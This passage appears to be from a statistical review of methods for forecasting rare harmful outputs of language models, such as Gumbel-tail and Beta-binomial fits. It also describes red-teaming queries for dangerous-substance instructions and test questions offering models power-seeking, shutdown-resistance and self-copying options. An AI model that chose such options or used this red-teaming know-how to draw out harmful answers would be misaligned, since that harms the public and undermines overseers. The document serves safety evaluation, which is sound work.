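The approximation improves as n grows, but very slowly for normal draws. *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) cites a 1979 result by Hall that, even with the best choice of cₙ and dₙ, the error shrinks no faster than 1/ln n. Halving the error therefore requires squaring the sample size, for example from a thousand draws to a million. In *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes*, Lei, Ma and Tian (2025) use a stricter measure of distance and different constants, and find an error proportional to (ln ln n)/ln n, which shrinks even more slowly.

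The speed of convergence depends on the scale of measurement. *Metastatistics of Extreme Values and its Application in Hydrology* (2012) considers quantities such as rainfall whose survival function is exp(−(x/C)ʷ). If w is 1, the distribution is exponential and the highest value approaches the Gumbel limit extremely fast. For other values of w, even a million draws may not be enough. But (x/C)ʷ is exponentially distributed, so an analyst who knows w can transform the data and get fast convergence. Jones and colleagues in effect assume that the double logarithm is the right transformation for elicitation probabilities. The theorem doesn't justify choosing it over, say, the square of the score or its exponential.

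Jones and colleagues expect this by analogy with the training of language models. Researchers have found that a model's average loss on new text falls as a power law in the amount of compute or data used in training. The loss is minus the log of the probability the model gives to the correct next token, so it resembles −ln p. Jones and colleagues suggest that taking the best of n queries is also a kind of optimisation, with each extra query acting like an extra training step. The highest score would then rise in proportion to ln n.

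This analogy, unlike the theorem, does lead to a straight line. Jones and colleagues correctly call the Gumbel limit a "much more general assumption", but it does not justify the forecast. The analogy is loose, because each training step starts from the result of the previous one and moves in a direction that reduces the loss, while random queries are independent of each other. Training laws also often include a constant for the loss that training cannot remove. An equivalent constant in −ln p would set a maximum elicitation probability below 1, and the line would eventually pass it.

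### A ceiling below 1

A maximum of this kind is plausible for the quantity Jones and colleagues mostly measured. To save computation, they usually recorded the probability of one fixed sentence, such as "Chlorine gas can be made by mixing bleach and vinegar". A model can word the same instructions in many ways, so even a query that always elicits them may produce that exact sentence only a few per cent of the time. Angell and colleagues criticise the use of one fixed sentence and offer importance sampling as a way to estimate the probability of any harmful answer.

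Suppose no query can raise the sentence's probability above 0.03. The score then cannot exceed −1.25, which the line in the example reaches at about 227,000 queries, so every forecast for a larger deployment is too high. The true curve would start bending away from the line before that point, and if it approached its maximum in the usual way, the limiting distribution would be Weibull rather than Gumbel. The forecasts would overestimate the probability of the exact sentence, but the probability of harmful instructions in any wording could still be much higher than forecast.

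The line has a better justification if elicitation probabilities can come arbitrarily close to 1. Near 1, −ln p is almost equal to 1 − p, the chance that the query fails. The curve is then straight if the share of queries with a failure rate below y is proportional to some power of y, as it is for many smooth distributions. (The power is one if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1.) But this argument applies only to queries that nearly always succeed, while the evaluator in the example fits the line to queries that fail at least 99.9% of the time and has no reason to expect the same power there. A mixture of different kinds of query could also bend the curve between these two ranges.

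### Standard checks on the shape

Hydrologists and insurers face the same problem when they estimate a flood or loss larger than any on record. Instead of assuming a Gumbel tail, they usually estimate ξ from the data. They choose a threshold u and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which observations exceed it:

Pr(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ is the same shape parameter as in the limit theorem. When ξ is zero, the right-hand side becomes exp(−y/σ), whose logarithm is the straight line of the Gumbel-tail method. A positive ξ makes the log survival function flatten, and a negative ξ makes it steepen until the score reaches its upper limit.

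The next table keeps the example's values at 100 and 1,000 queries and changes only ξ.

| Shape ξ | Q(n) at a million queries | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| −0.1 | 0.019 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.054 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.51 | 1 |

Small changes in shape matter more than anything else in the calculation, and they are hard to detect. The maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ has a standard error of (1 + ξ)/√k, according to the large-sample formula given by Belzile and Davison. For a ξ near zero, this is 0.32 with ten points, so every row of the table would be compatible with the data. It falls to 0.1 with 100 points and 0.05 with 400. Belzile and Davison recommend fitting at least about 20 points.

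The fitted ξ can be noticeably different from zero even when the limit is Gumbel. Belzile and Davison say that for normal data it is negative "for all practical purposes". Their formula for the effective shape gives −0.13 at the one-in-100 quantile of a normal distribution, −0.08 at one in 1,000 and −0.04 at one in a million. Fisher and Tippett noticed in 1928 that a Weibull distribution describes the highest of n normal draws better than the Gumbel does, according to *The PORTSEA (Portuguese School of Extremes and Applications)* (2024). *Penultimate Analysis of the Conditional Multivariate Extremes Tail Model* (2019) reports that letting the shape vary with n reduces the error for normal draws from about 1/ln n to about 1/(ln n)².

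One common check uses a property called threshold stability. If the amounts above u follow a generalised Pareto distribution, then so do the amounts above any higher threshold v, with the same ξ and with scale σ + ξ(v − u). The evaluator fits the distribution above a series of rising thresholds and plots the estimates of ξ, which should level off once the threshold is high enough. For the Gumbel-tail method to be right, they should level off at zero, and the scale should stop changing.

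Another check is the mean-excess plot, which shows the average amount by which observations above a threshold v exceed v. Under a generalised Pareto distribution with ξ below 1, this average is a linear function of v with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). If the log survival function is straight, the plot should be flat. In the worked example, scores above any high threshold should exceed it by 0.125 on average. If the scores were normal, the average excess would fall from 0.18 at the one-in-10 quantile to 0.13 at one in 100 and 0.10 at one in 1,000. With 10,000 queries, an evaluator could see the first drop clearly, because the averages at the first two thresholds would have standard errors of about 0.005 and 0.012. With 1,000 queries, the average at the one-in-100 quantile would come from ten scores and have a standard error of about 0.04, nearly as large as the drop.

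Reading such plots takes judgement, as *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* (2022) acknowledges. Neighbouring thresholds share most of their data, so the estimates can drift together and resemble a trend or a plateau. Belzile and Davison add that a stable estimate does not show that the distribution fits, and recommend also plotting the observed quantiles against the fitted ones.

Belzile and Davison also show how much the choice of threshold can matter, using 3,311 daily rainfall totals from summers in Padua. Fourteen methods based on the generalised Pareto distribution put the 100-year rainfall level between 108 and 125 millimetres, although their thresholds left between 34 and 663 observations. Another 21 methods, mostly built on the Hill estimator, gave estimates from 48 to 348 millimetres. The Hill estimator assumes a positive ξ for the quantity being measured, and several of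 the worst estimates came from methods that used more than 500 observations, many of them not extreme. They conclude that most distributions change gradually from bulk to tail, so no threshold is exactly right.

Jones and colleagues could have run these checks on their own data. In their main experiments, they generated 100,000 queries for each dangerous substance, then removed those that gave away the answer. The top 1% of a full set of 100,000 would contain 1,000 scores. That would give a standard error for ξ of about 0.03, small enough to distinguish a straight line (ξ = 0) from a curve with ξ = −0.1. They leave tests of fit and uncertainty estimates for future work.

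## Tests of the Gumbel-tail forecasts on Claude models

Jones and colleagues tested the accuracy of their forecasts, but not the shape of the tail. They scored far more queries than an evaluator normally would, set most of them aside, and used the small sample that remained to forecast the highest scores among those set aside. The forecasts beat the log-normal baseline in most tests, though not by much when the sample had only 100 queries. They tended to be too high, whereas forecasts in a later test on other companies' models were too low.

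### Instructions for dangerous substances

The main experiment covered ten chemical and nine biological substances. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had tuned only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out one piece of dangerous information. Jones and colleagues removed any query that contained the key word of the answer, since a real attacker would not know it. They then measured how likely four models were to reply with one fixed sentence containing the information. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024, and their base models. Fixing the sentence let them calculate its probability from the model's token probabilities in a single run, without sampling any answers.

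For each forecast, they took a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries and a separate "deployment" set of 10,000 to 90,000. They forecast the highest elicitation probability in the deployment set and measured the error in orders of magnitude, so that an error of 1 is a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 for the Gumbel-tail method and 2.4 for the log-normal baseline, or factors of about 47 and 235. Averaging the published errors over all deployment sizes shows how much the sample size matters:

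| Queries in the sample | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.02 | 2.41 |
| 200 | 1.70 | 2.40 |
| 500 | 1.63 | 2.35 |
| 1,000 | 1.34 | 2.33 |

The baseline barely improves with more data. A hundred scores are already enough to estimate the mean and standard deviation fairly well, so most of the baseline's error probably comes from assuming a normal distribution. The Gumbel-tail method improves a lot, because the ten highest scores lie further into the tail when the sample is larger.

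With 100 evaluation queries, the Gumbel-tail method's modest advantage in the table comes mostly from the three largest deployment sizes. For deployments of up to 60,000 queries, its average error was 2.18, against 2.30 for the baseline. For deployments of 10,000 queries, it did slightly worse than the baseline, with an error of 2.15 against 2.10. An evaluator with only 100 queries has little reason to prefer it for this forecast.

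Some of the error is unavoidable because the highest score varies by chance. Suppose the tail is perfectly straight with |a| = 8, as in the earlier worked example, and one query in n has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸. An evaluator who knew this threshold exactly would still miss the actual maximum by about 0.9 orders of magnitude on average. If the probabilities in the experiment were that small, an error of 1.34 would be respectable.

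Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth across all settings, including those with only 100 sample queries. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86%, which they repeat in their summary for general readers. That case is favourable because 900 is near the top of the range of sample sizes and errors happened to be low for deployments of 90,000. Averaged over the four sample sizes, the error fell from 1.65 at 80,000 queries to 1.28 at 90,000, even though the forecasts extrapolated further.

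One possible reason for the drop is that fewer substances took part. A forecast from 900 queries to 90,000 needs 90,900 queries, so a substance would drop out if the key-word filter had removed more than 9,100 of its 100,000. In any case, each model and substance could supply only one such test. (The detailed results list samples of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 queries but not 900, so there is no baseline to set beside the 86%.)

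If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude and the average error was 1.67 orders, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.4 orders on average, or a factor of about 2,500.

### Too high or too low

The Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, whose underestimates also tended to be larger. This is probably the method's main advantage for a developer deciding whether to release a model, because an underestimate makes the model look safer than it is.

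Jones and colleagues compare both figures with 50%, the share they expect for an unbiased method. But the highest of n scores exceeds Q(n) about 63% of the time, so a perfect forecast of Q(n) would be "too low" in about 63% of tests. The baseline forecasts the average maximum, which the actual maximum exceeds about 43% of the time. Each method is 29 percentage points away from its correct benchmark, because one tends to forecast too high and the other too low.

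### From quantiles to frequencies

For the second measure, behaviour frequency, Jones and colleagues needed queries with fairly high elicitation probabilities, but the probability of a full sentence was usually too small. They instead used the probability of the key word alone, given the query and the part of the answer before it. This corresponds to an attacker who can write the beginning of the model's reply.

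They set thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and forecast how often a query would exceed them, using 1,000 random samples for each substance. They counted only cases where the fraction of queries exceeding the threshold was less than one divided by the sample size, so a typical sample would contain none or perhaps one. As the sample grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, the Gumbel-tail method's average error fell from 0.84 to 0.76 orders of magnitude, while the baseline's rose from 3.31 to 4.04. At 1,000 queries, the method was typically off by a factor of 6 and the baseline by a factor of 11,000.

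The gap is much wider than before because a small error in a quantile becomes a large error in a frequency. Under the eighth-power rule of the worked example, a forecaster who puts the one-in-a-million query at 0.045 when its true elicitation probability is 0.1 is off by a factor of 2.2, but underestimates the frequency of queries above 0.1 by a factor of 11. The normal curve gets steeper further out, which makes the error worse. This may also be why the baseline did worse with larger samples, which restrict the test to rarer events further along the curve.

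Jones and colleagues then averaged the forecasts from many samples on a log scale before comparing them with the truth. The Gumbel-tail error halved, to between 0.37 and 0.40, but the baseline's error fell only slightly, to 3.07 with 100 queries and 3.93 with 1,000. About half of the Gumbel-tail error therefore came from which queries happened to be in the sample, while nearly all of the baseline's error came from the shape of the distribution it assumes. A real evaluator has only one sample, so the error before averaging is the relevant one.

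This is the strongest result for the method, but it covers only frequencies down to one in 100,000, which Jones and colleagues could measure by counting occurrences in about 100,000 queries.

### The chance of at least one harmful answer

The Gumbel-tail method also forecast aggregate risk, measured here with the fixed sentence, more accurately than the baseline. From 1,000 sample queries, its average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the baseline. Its error grew slowly with deployment size, from 1.14 at 10,000 queries to 1.36 at 500,000.

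The larger deployments are a weaker test than they appear because Jones and colleagues drew them with replacement from the same 100,000 queries. A simulated deployment of 500,000 therefore repeats queries and includes none worse than the worst of the original set. They acknowledge that sampling this way slightly underestimates the true risk. In the worked example, queries rarer than one in 100,000 supply about a ninth of the risk that comes from the top thousandth, so "slightly" seems fair. But the experiment provides no evidence about the curve beyond one in 100,000.

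### Misaligned choices under different system prompts

The second set of experiments replaced attackers with ordinary business customers. Developers who build a product on a language model usually give the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions about its role and tone. Jones and colleagues asked whether any harmless-looking system prompt would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a misaligned action. They had the same model write about 100,000 system prompts by combining 21 fields of work, 15 tones, three levels of detail and three degrees of reliance on examples, with 35 prompts for each combination.

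Under each system prompt, the model answered multiple-choice questions with two options, one of them misaligned. Of these questions, 41 were about seeking power, 33 about avoiding shutdown and 33 about the model copying itself or important information elsewhere. One question asked whether the model would accept a temporary shutdown for an update or resist it. The elicitation probability was the probability of the misaligned option, and the forecast target was its highest value across all system prompts in the deployment set.

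The average error was 0.06 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. These errors are far smaller than those for dangerous substances, but the task was much easier. If one system prompt in the sample already gives the misaligned option a probability above 0.5, the maximum in deployment will probably lie between 0.5 and 1, and any forecast in that range will be within a factor of two of it.

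A forecast is most useful when no prompt in the sample has passed 0.5, because the developer has not yet seen a system prompt that makes the model prefer the misaligned option. In those cases, the Gumbel-tail method's error was 0.19 on the log10 scale and the comparison method's was 0.28, or factors of about 1.5 and 1.9. On the plain probability scale, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, so the Gumbel-tail method's error was about a fifth lower. The summary for general readers describes it as 2.5 times lower, but that figure compares the errors over all questions, 0.05 and 0.12.

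Jones and colleagues also combined random sets of ten questions into a single score, for instance by averaging the ten probabilities. For these sets, the Gumbel-tail method had a lower log error than the baseline (0.10 against 0.14) but a higher absolute error (0.07 against 0.06).

The methods again differed clearly in forecasting how many system prompts would push the model past 0.5. Measured only on samples where no prompt had done so, the Gumbel-tail method's error was 1.05 orders of magnitude and the other method's was 4.10. Increasing the sample from 100 to 1,000 prompts barely changed the Gumbel-tail error, which fell to 1.03.

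A model that chooses "resist the shutdown" on a questionnaire would not necessarily resist a real shutdown, and Jones and colleagues note that the answers may not match the model's behaviour on open-ended prompts. The experiment does show that the method can work when nobody is trying to provoke the model.

### Choosing a model to write the attacks

The third application was red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A tester who wants the single most effective query can pay either for many queries written by Claude 3.5 Haiku or for fewer, probably better ones written by the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries from each model to forecast the best result for each option. They tried deployment budgets worth 10,000 to 90,000 Haiku queries and assumed that a Sonnet query cost 10 to 100 times as much as a Haiku query.

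Across 223 settings, the forecasts identified the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always guessing the option that won more often. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. This figure is more useful to a tester, because choosing wrongly between two similar options does little harm, but Jones and colleagues don't say how often the majority guess was right in those cases. Many of the settings also share queries because they differ only in budget or assumed price, so they amount to far fewer than 223 independent tests.

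The method's forecasts tend to be too high, and Jones and colleagues found that the overestimate grows as the forecast extends further beyond the sample. Suppose each writer supplies 500 sample queries, and the budget buys either 50,000 queries from Haiku or 5,000 from Sonnet, which costs ten times as much per query. The Haiku forecast then has to reach 100 times beyond the sample, and the Sonnet forecast only 10 times, so the bias should favour Haiku, the cheaper writer.

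### Why the forecasts lean high

The forecasts of misaligned choices show the same tendency. With samples of 100 system prompts, 27% of forecasts were too low for deployments of 10,000, but only 17% were too low for deployments of 90,000. An obvious explanation is that the true curve bends below the fitted line, as it would for normally distributed scores or for a probability with a ceiling below 1, so the line overshoots by more the further it is extended. This is an inference, since Jones and colleagues did not measure the curvature.

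Some evidence for such a bend comes from a related quantity. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, had four open models each continue 30,000 text prompts and scored the results with an automatic toxicity classifier. On a logit scale, which nearly coincides with the elicitation score for probabilities close to 1, the estimated shape parameters ξ for the top 1% of scores were −0.004, −0.055, −0.099 and −0.179. A value of zero corresponds to a straight line. The 95% intervals for the last two models excluded zero, suggesting that their tails have an upper limit. But Zhou measured how toxic one sampled answer was, not the probability of a particular answer, so the result is only suggestive for the Claude tests.

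Zhou also warns about small samples. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise ξ by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. The pilot used the 100 highest scores, ten times as many as the Gumbel-tail method uses, and its fit passed a standard goodness-of-fit test.

The fitting step can push forecasts up even when the tail is perfectly straight, so a bend may not be needed to explain the upward lean. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) infer from the published plot that Jones and colleagues gave the ith highest of m scores a survival probability of i/(m + 1). This would produce the same slope as i/m, and so the same 17% bias in |a|.

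The bias arises because the method usually plots the highest score in a sample as less rare than it is. Averaged on a log scale, the highest of 1,000 scores is a one-in-1,780 score, but the method plots it as one in 1,001. It plots the tenth highest almost correctly, as one in 100 when the average is one in 105. The two points are therefore too close together in rarity, which makes the line too steep between them and beyond the sample.

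This effect can be large when the probabilities are very small. Take the straight tail with |a| = 8 again, and suppose that one query in 100,000 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸. If the ten highest of 1,000 sample scores fall at their average positions, the forecast for 100,000 queries is about 2 × 10⁻⁷, or 20 times too high. Like the error from a bend, this error grows as the extrapolation gets longer.

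The two explanations have different remedies. Schwarzer and Niekum derive other survival probabilities that remove the average bias when the tail is straight, so Jones and colleagues could refit their lines with these. If the forecasts still tended to be too high, a curved tail would be the more likely cause.

### Tests on other models

Schwarzer and Niekum did not repeat the experiment on dangerous substances, because that would have meant releasing material that could help someone cause harm. They instead used real user prompts marked as toxic in the WildChat collection. Their score came from the probability that a model would begin its reply with a word from a list of offensive terms. They tested eleven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

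The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven. In one example with the smallest Qwen3 model, a line fitted to the 50 highest of 250 scores gave a forecast for 2,050 further prompts that was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, although the deployment set was only about eight times as large as the sample. (They chose this example to illustrate a large error.)

These errors may go in opposite directions because the prompts differ. In the Claude misuse tests, one set of instructions produced all the queries about a given substance, so they were probably fairly similar. WildChat prompts come from many people who want different things, and a sample of 250 can easily miss a kind of request that produces the highest scores. If so, the tendency to overestimate in the Claude tests can't be relied on as a safety margin for real traffic.

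A critique by Pernice and Aranguri in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* similarly suggests that the power law may reflect how harmfulness varies between prompts in a dataset more than how a model's outputs vary. The red-teaming experiment partly supports this. In one published example, the highest elicitation probability rose faster with the number of queries when Sonnet wrote them than when Haiku did. The fitted line therefore depends on both the model and the source of queries, and a developer who changes either would need to fit it again.

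Among these studies, only Angell and colleagues also forecast worst-case risk on unseen queries. They found their predictions reliable at several thresholds, but they extrapolated only from about 2,300 queries to 5,400, a factor of just over 2, compared with factors of 10 to 900 in the Claude tests.

### Training a model to fit the forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum also put the method to a new use by training the model so that the existing forecast would be accurate, rather than improving the forecaster. At each step, they randomly split a set of prompts into a small sample and a large deployment set, fitted the line to the sample, and adjusted the model to reduce the line's error on the deployment set.

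They tried this on a small Qwen3 model instructed never to reveal a password. Each sample had 44 prompts and each deployment set had 891, including a few unusually effective attacks that the sample generally missed. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Training the model simply to leak less, or correcting the forecasts afterwards, reduced the error by a factor of less than six.

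A model can become less safe even as forecasts of its behaviour become more accurate. When Schwarzer and Niekum kept the same split throughout training and left out a safeguard that ignores any push that would raise a prompt's risk score, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability on new passwords rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. With the safeguard, training made the forecast more accurate and greatly lowered the highest leak probability. On the WildChat prompts, a version of the training that aims to change the model as little as possible cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

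### A different line to extrapolate

Pernice and Aranguri avoid depending on a dataset by extrapolating separately for each prompt. They start with a version of the model that has lost most of its tendency to refuse, and mix its logits with those of the original in varying proportions. Harmful answers are common when the mix is mostly the modified model and become rare as the original's share grows. Their frequency falls roughly in a straight line on a log scale, so an evaluator can measure it where it is high and extend the line to the original model.

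Pernice and Aranguri tested their method on harmful requests that had drawn no harmful answer from Qwen 3 4B in 100 attempts. It distinguished requests that would succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts from those that would not, and matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers. This result measures how well the method ranks requests, so estimates that were all ten times too high would have scored just as well. Pernice and Aranguri also say that their straight line is an empirical finding that may not hold in other settings.

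## Fits to counts from repeated attempts

Most of the forecasts on Claude models used the exact probability of one fixed sentence. For a broader behaviour, such as giving useful instructions in any wording, the evaluator has to sample k answers to each query, count how many show the behaviour, and divide by k to estimate the elicitation probability. A tail fitted to these estimates can be badly wrong when the true probabilities are small. Several research groups have instead fitted a distribution to the counts, though to answer a different question about risk.

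### Lucky queries at the top

A query with no hits has an estimated probability of zero and an elicitation score of minus infinity. One such query makes it impossible to fit a normal curve to all the scores, because the fit requires a finite mean. The Gumbel-tail method uses only the ten highest scores, so it can still work if at least ten queries have a hit.

But those ten queries may rank highest only by luck. Suppose that 10,000 queries all have an elicitation probability of 0.001, and the evaluator samples 100 answers to each. About 9,050 queries will have no hits, 906 will have one, 45 will have two, and one or two will have three. The ten highest estimates are therefore all 0.02 or more, at least twenty times the true value.

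Extending the line makes the error larger. If one query has three hits and the next nine have two each, the fitted line gives a probability of about 0.07 for the worst of a million queries, but the true value is still 0.001. The highest count among a million such queries would usually be four out of 100, so even the counts would not rise as fast as the line predicts.

This bias is smaller when the expected number of hits per query is larger. If all 10,000 queries had a probability of 0.5, the highest count would be about 69 out of 100, only 1.4 times the expected 50. The bias is also smaller when the queries' true probabilities differ, because some of the top ten then belong there.

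An evaluator can remove the effect of lucky first samples from the ten estimates by sampling new answers to those ten queries. In the example, 10,000 new answers to each would produce about ten hits per query and add 100,000 answers to the million already sampled. This would still miss dangerous queries that got few hits the first time by chance. A query with a probability of 0.01, ten times that of the others, would have fewer than two hits in its first 100 answers about 74% of the time, and so would probably miss the top ten.

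### The test on Claude 3.5 Haiku

Jones and colleagues ran a smaller version of their dangerous-substances experiment in which they sampled answers repeatedly and counted the useful ones. They used 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku and classed an answer as useful if it contained the key word. They sampled 100 answers to each query, or 500 for substances where fewer than ten queries had produced a useful answer. They included only substances for which no query in a small trial had reached a 0.5 probability of a useful answer, since a developer would want a forecast in these cases.

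Forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries predicted the highest elicitation probability in deployment sets of 1,000 to 10,000, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Using the highest probability in the sample as the forecast gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 3. There was no log-normal baseline because too many queries had no hits. For behaviour frequency, the average error was 0.76 orders of magnitude, about the same as in the test with exact key-word probabilities.

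Jones and colleagues looked separately at cases where the highest probability was below 0.5 in the sample but above 0.5 in deployment. The forecasts correctly exceeded 0.5 in 75% of these cases. This figure is hard to interpret because they do not report the rate of false alarms, and always predicting a value above 0.5 would have scored 100%.

Luck in the counts probably had little effect on this test. The highest probability in the sample differed from the highest in deployment by 0.29 on average, so the deployment maxima must often have been large. At a probability of 0.3, an estimate from 100 answers has a standard error of only about 0.05. But the test could not have revealed a serious upward bias, because the "actual" maxima were also the highest of many counts. For a behaviour with probabilities near 0.001, the forecast and the measured maximum could agree closely while both were twenty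 times too high.

### From exponential decay to a power law

Researchers who fit counts directly usually start with a fixed set of queries and estimate the share that will produce the behaviour at least once in k attempts. This can be the share of mathematics problems that a model solves or the share of harmful requests that succeed.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, try to explain an apparent contradiction in the data on repeated attempts. A query with elicitation probability p fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. Yet across a set of queries, the share with no success after k attempts often shrinks much more slowly, roughly as a negative power of k.

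The explanation is that queries differ in p. If f(p) is the density of elicitation probabilities across queries, the expected share with no success after k attempts is

F(k) = ∫ (1 − p)ᵏ f(p) dp, taken from 0 to 1.

When k is large, (1 − p)ᵏ is close to e^(−kp), which is nearly zero unless p is about 1/k or smaller. Only the density near zero therefore matters. Suppose that it behaves like C·p^(b−1) there, for some constants C and b. Substituting u = kp gives

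F(k) ≈ C ∫ p^(b−1) e^(−kp) dp = C·Γ(b)·k^(−b),

where Γ(b) is the gamma function, a fixed number for a given b. Each query still fails exponentially, but after k attempts most of the survivors have probabilities below about 1/k, and the share of such queries falls only as a power of k. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions. If the average follows a power law with exponent b, the density near zero must be proportional to p^(b−1).

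The Beta distribution is a convenient curve with this property. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1), so α sets its shape near zero and β its shape near one. The power law then has exponent α. The table uses α = 0.4 and β = 4, which give an average probability of 0.091. It compares the share of queries with no success under this distribution with the share when every query has that average probability.

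| Attempts per query | Beta distribution | All queries at 0.091 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 39% |
| 100 | 26% | 0.007% |
| 1,000 | 11% | practically none |
| 10,000 | 4.2% | practically none |

Using the average probability for every query therefore greatly overstates how many will succeed. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) forecasts repeated success on reasoning questions from ten samples each. It warns against using the average and instead uses a Beta-based fit to allow for differences between questions.

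For some sets of queries, the failure share does not follow a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues show that if every query's p is above some minimum, the failure share eventually falls exponentially. They use a similar argument to explain why the failure share for harmful requests to Meta's Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power law. Every request succeeded within the number of attempts allowed, so there was no group of very resistant requests to slow the average decline.

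Unlike the Gumbel line, which concerns the high end of the distribution, the power law concerns the low end. A developer can use α to forecast how many of today's resistant requests will still be resistant after 1,000 attempts. But α can't be used to estimate how dangerous the worst of a million new queries will be. Under a Beta distribution, that depends on β, and the fitted β would be a risky guide because it depends mostly on ordinary queries. In many of the data sets that Schaeffer and colleagues examined, no query had a probability above 0.01 or 0.1, yet a standard Beta curve extends to 1. They added a third parameter to lower this maximum and found that it was critical for a good fit.

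### Fitting the counts

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, fit the Beta distribution without first turning each count into a probability. They assume that every query's p comes from a Beta distribution and that its hits in n attempts follow a binomial distribution. The chance of seeing s hits is then

Pr(s) = (n choose s) × B(s + α, n − s + β) / B(α, β),

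where B is the beta function, which makes the probabilities sum to one. They choose the α and β that make the observed counts most likely.

This Beta-binomial fit can include queries with no hits, because zero is a possible count. It also accounts for chance variation in the counts. In the example with 10,000 identical queries, the counts vary about as much as chance predicts, so the fit would show little or no real difference between queries. If it gave α = 10 and β = 9,990, its estimate for a query with two hits in 100 would be (10 + 2)/(10,000 + 100), or about 0.0012, instead of the raw rate of 0.02.

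Kazdan and Schaeffer worked on both papers. In the earlier one, Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the estimated probabilities into bins and fitted a curve to the number in each bin. In the later one, Kazdan and colleagues say this method puts too much weight near zero and so underestimates success over many attempts. They also found that the third parameter did not improve their predictions, which makes sense because it changes the high end of the distribution and their predictions depend on the low end.

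They object more strongly to the most common method, plotting the success rate against the number of attempts, k, on logarithmic scales and extending a straight line. The points come from the same answers, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The values of k may also be too small for the power law to hold. For example, if the failure share is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.2, it falls from 100% at one attempt to 15% at ten, and a line through those points gives 0.4% at 1,000 attempts. The true figure is 2.6%, because the second term shrinks more slowly and makes up most of the total by then.

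The Beta-binomial fit avoids the first two problems, but it still depends on an assumption about probabilities too small to measure reliably. To forecast from 100 attempts to 1,000, the evaluator needs to know how many queries have probabilities between about 0.001 and 0.01. A query with a probability of 0.003 produces no hits in 100 attempts 74% of the time, and its count then matches that of a query that can never succeed. The fit separates the two only by assuming that the Beta curve, whose shape comes largely from easier queries, still holds at probabilities near zero.

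Kazdan and colleagues give an example in which half of the problems have a success probability of 0.3 and the other half are impossible, so the success rate can never exceed 50%. When attempts are spread evenly across the problems, their method overestimates success because it treats the impossible problems as hard but solvable. They reduce this error by always giving the next attempt to a problem with the fewest successes so far, so that most attempts go to the hard problems.

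The fit also fails completely when no query has a hit. The likelihood is then highest when the curve puts all its weight at zero, so the fit forecasts no risk at any number of attempts. A Beta-binomial fit can therefore forecast how quickly resistant queries will produce a hit, but only after other queries have produced one.

### How far the Beta fits have been tested

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their estimator mainly on artificial data, where they knew the true exponent. Its relative error was about a tenth that of a straight-line fit. On real data, they only compared the exponents from the two methods, using all the available attempts, and the exponents roughly agreed. This agreement supports the explanation of where the power law comes from, but does not test a forecast.

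Kazdan and colleagues tested forecasts on real data from collections of programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests, with 10,000 recorded attempts at each item. They used an average of 1 to 100 attempts per item to forecast success rates for up to 1,000 attempts. Their forecasts were more accurate than those of the earlier methods in almost every setting, and for some models the mean squared error was more than ten times lower. The straight-line method often predicted success rates above 100%.

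In one artificial test, with 64 problems and only 256 attempts in total, the Beta-binomial forecast for 1,000 attempts was typically off by 0.4 percentage points, compared with 17 for the binned fit. The true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is a Beta distribution with α = β = 1, so the Beta-binomial fit assumed exactly the right shape. For real problems, Kazdan and colleagues could not measure success probabilities below about 10⁻⁴. They acknowledge that companies need forecasts for several orders of magnitude more attempts than the paper tested.

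Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, apply the same model to safety testing. They estimate α from the counts, then start from the failure share observed after n attempts and forecast

failure share after N attempts = (failure share after n attempts) × (n/N)^α.

In the earlier table, 26% of queries had no success after 100 attempts. With α = 0.4, this formula gives 10.5% still without a success after 1,000 attempts, compared with an exact figure of 10.6%. Starting from an observed share makes the forecast independent of β and corrects for some of the mismatch between the real distribution and a Beta curve.

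The method was tested on 159 harmful requests, using all twelve combinations of three automated attack methods, two models and two automatic judges. From 100 attempts per request, it forecast the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. The baseline took each request's observed success rate as its true rate and was off by 12 points. Its error was large because it assumed that any request with no successes in 100 attempts would never succeed.

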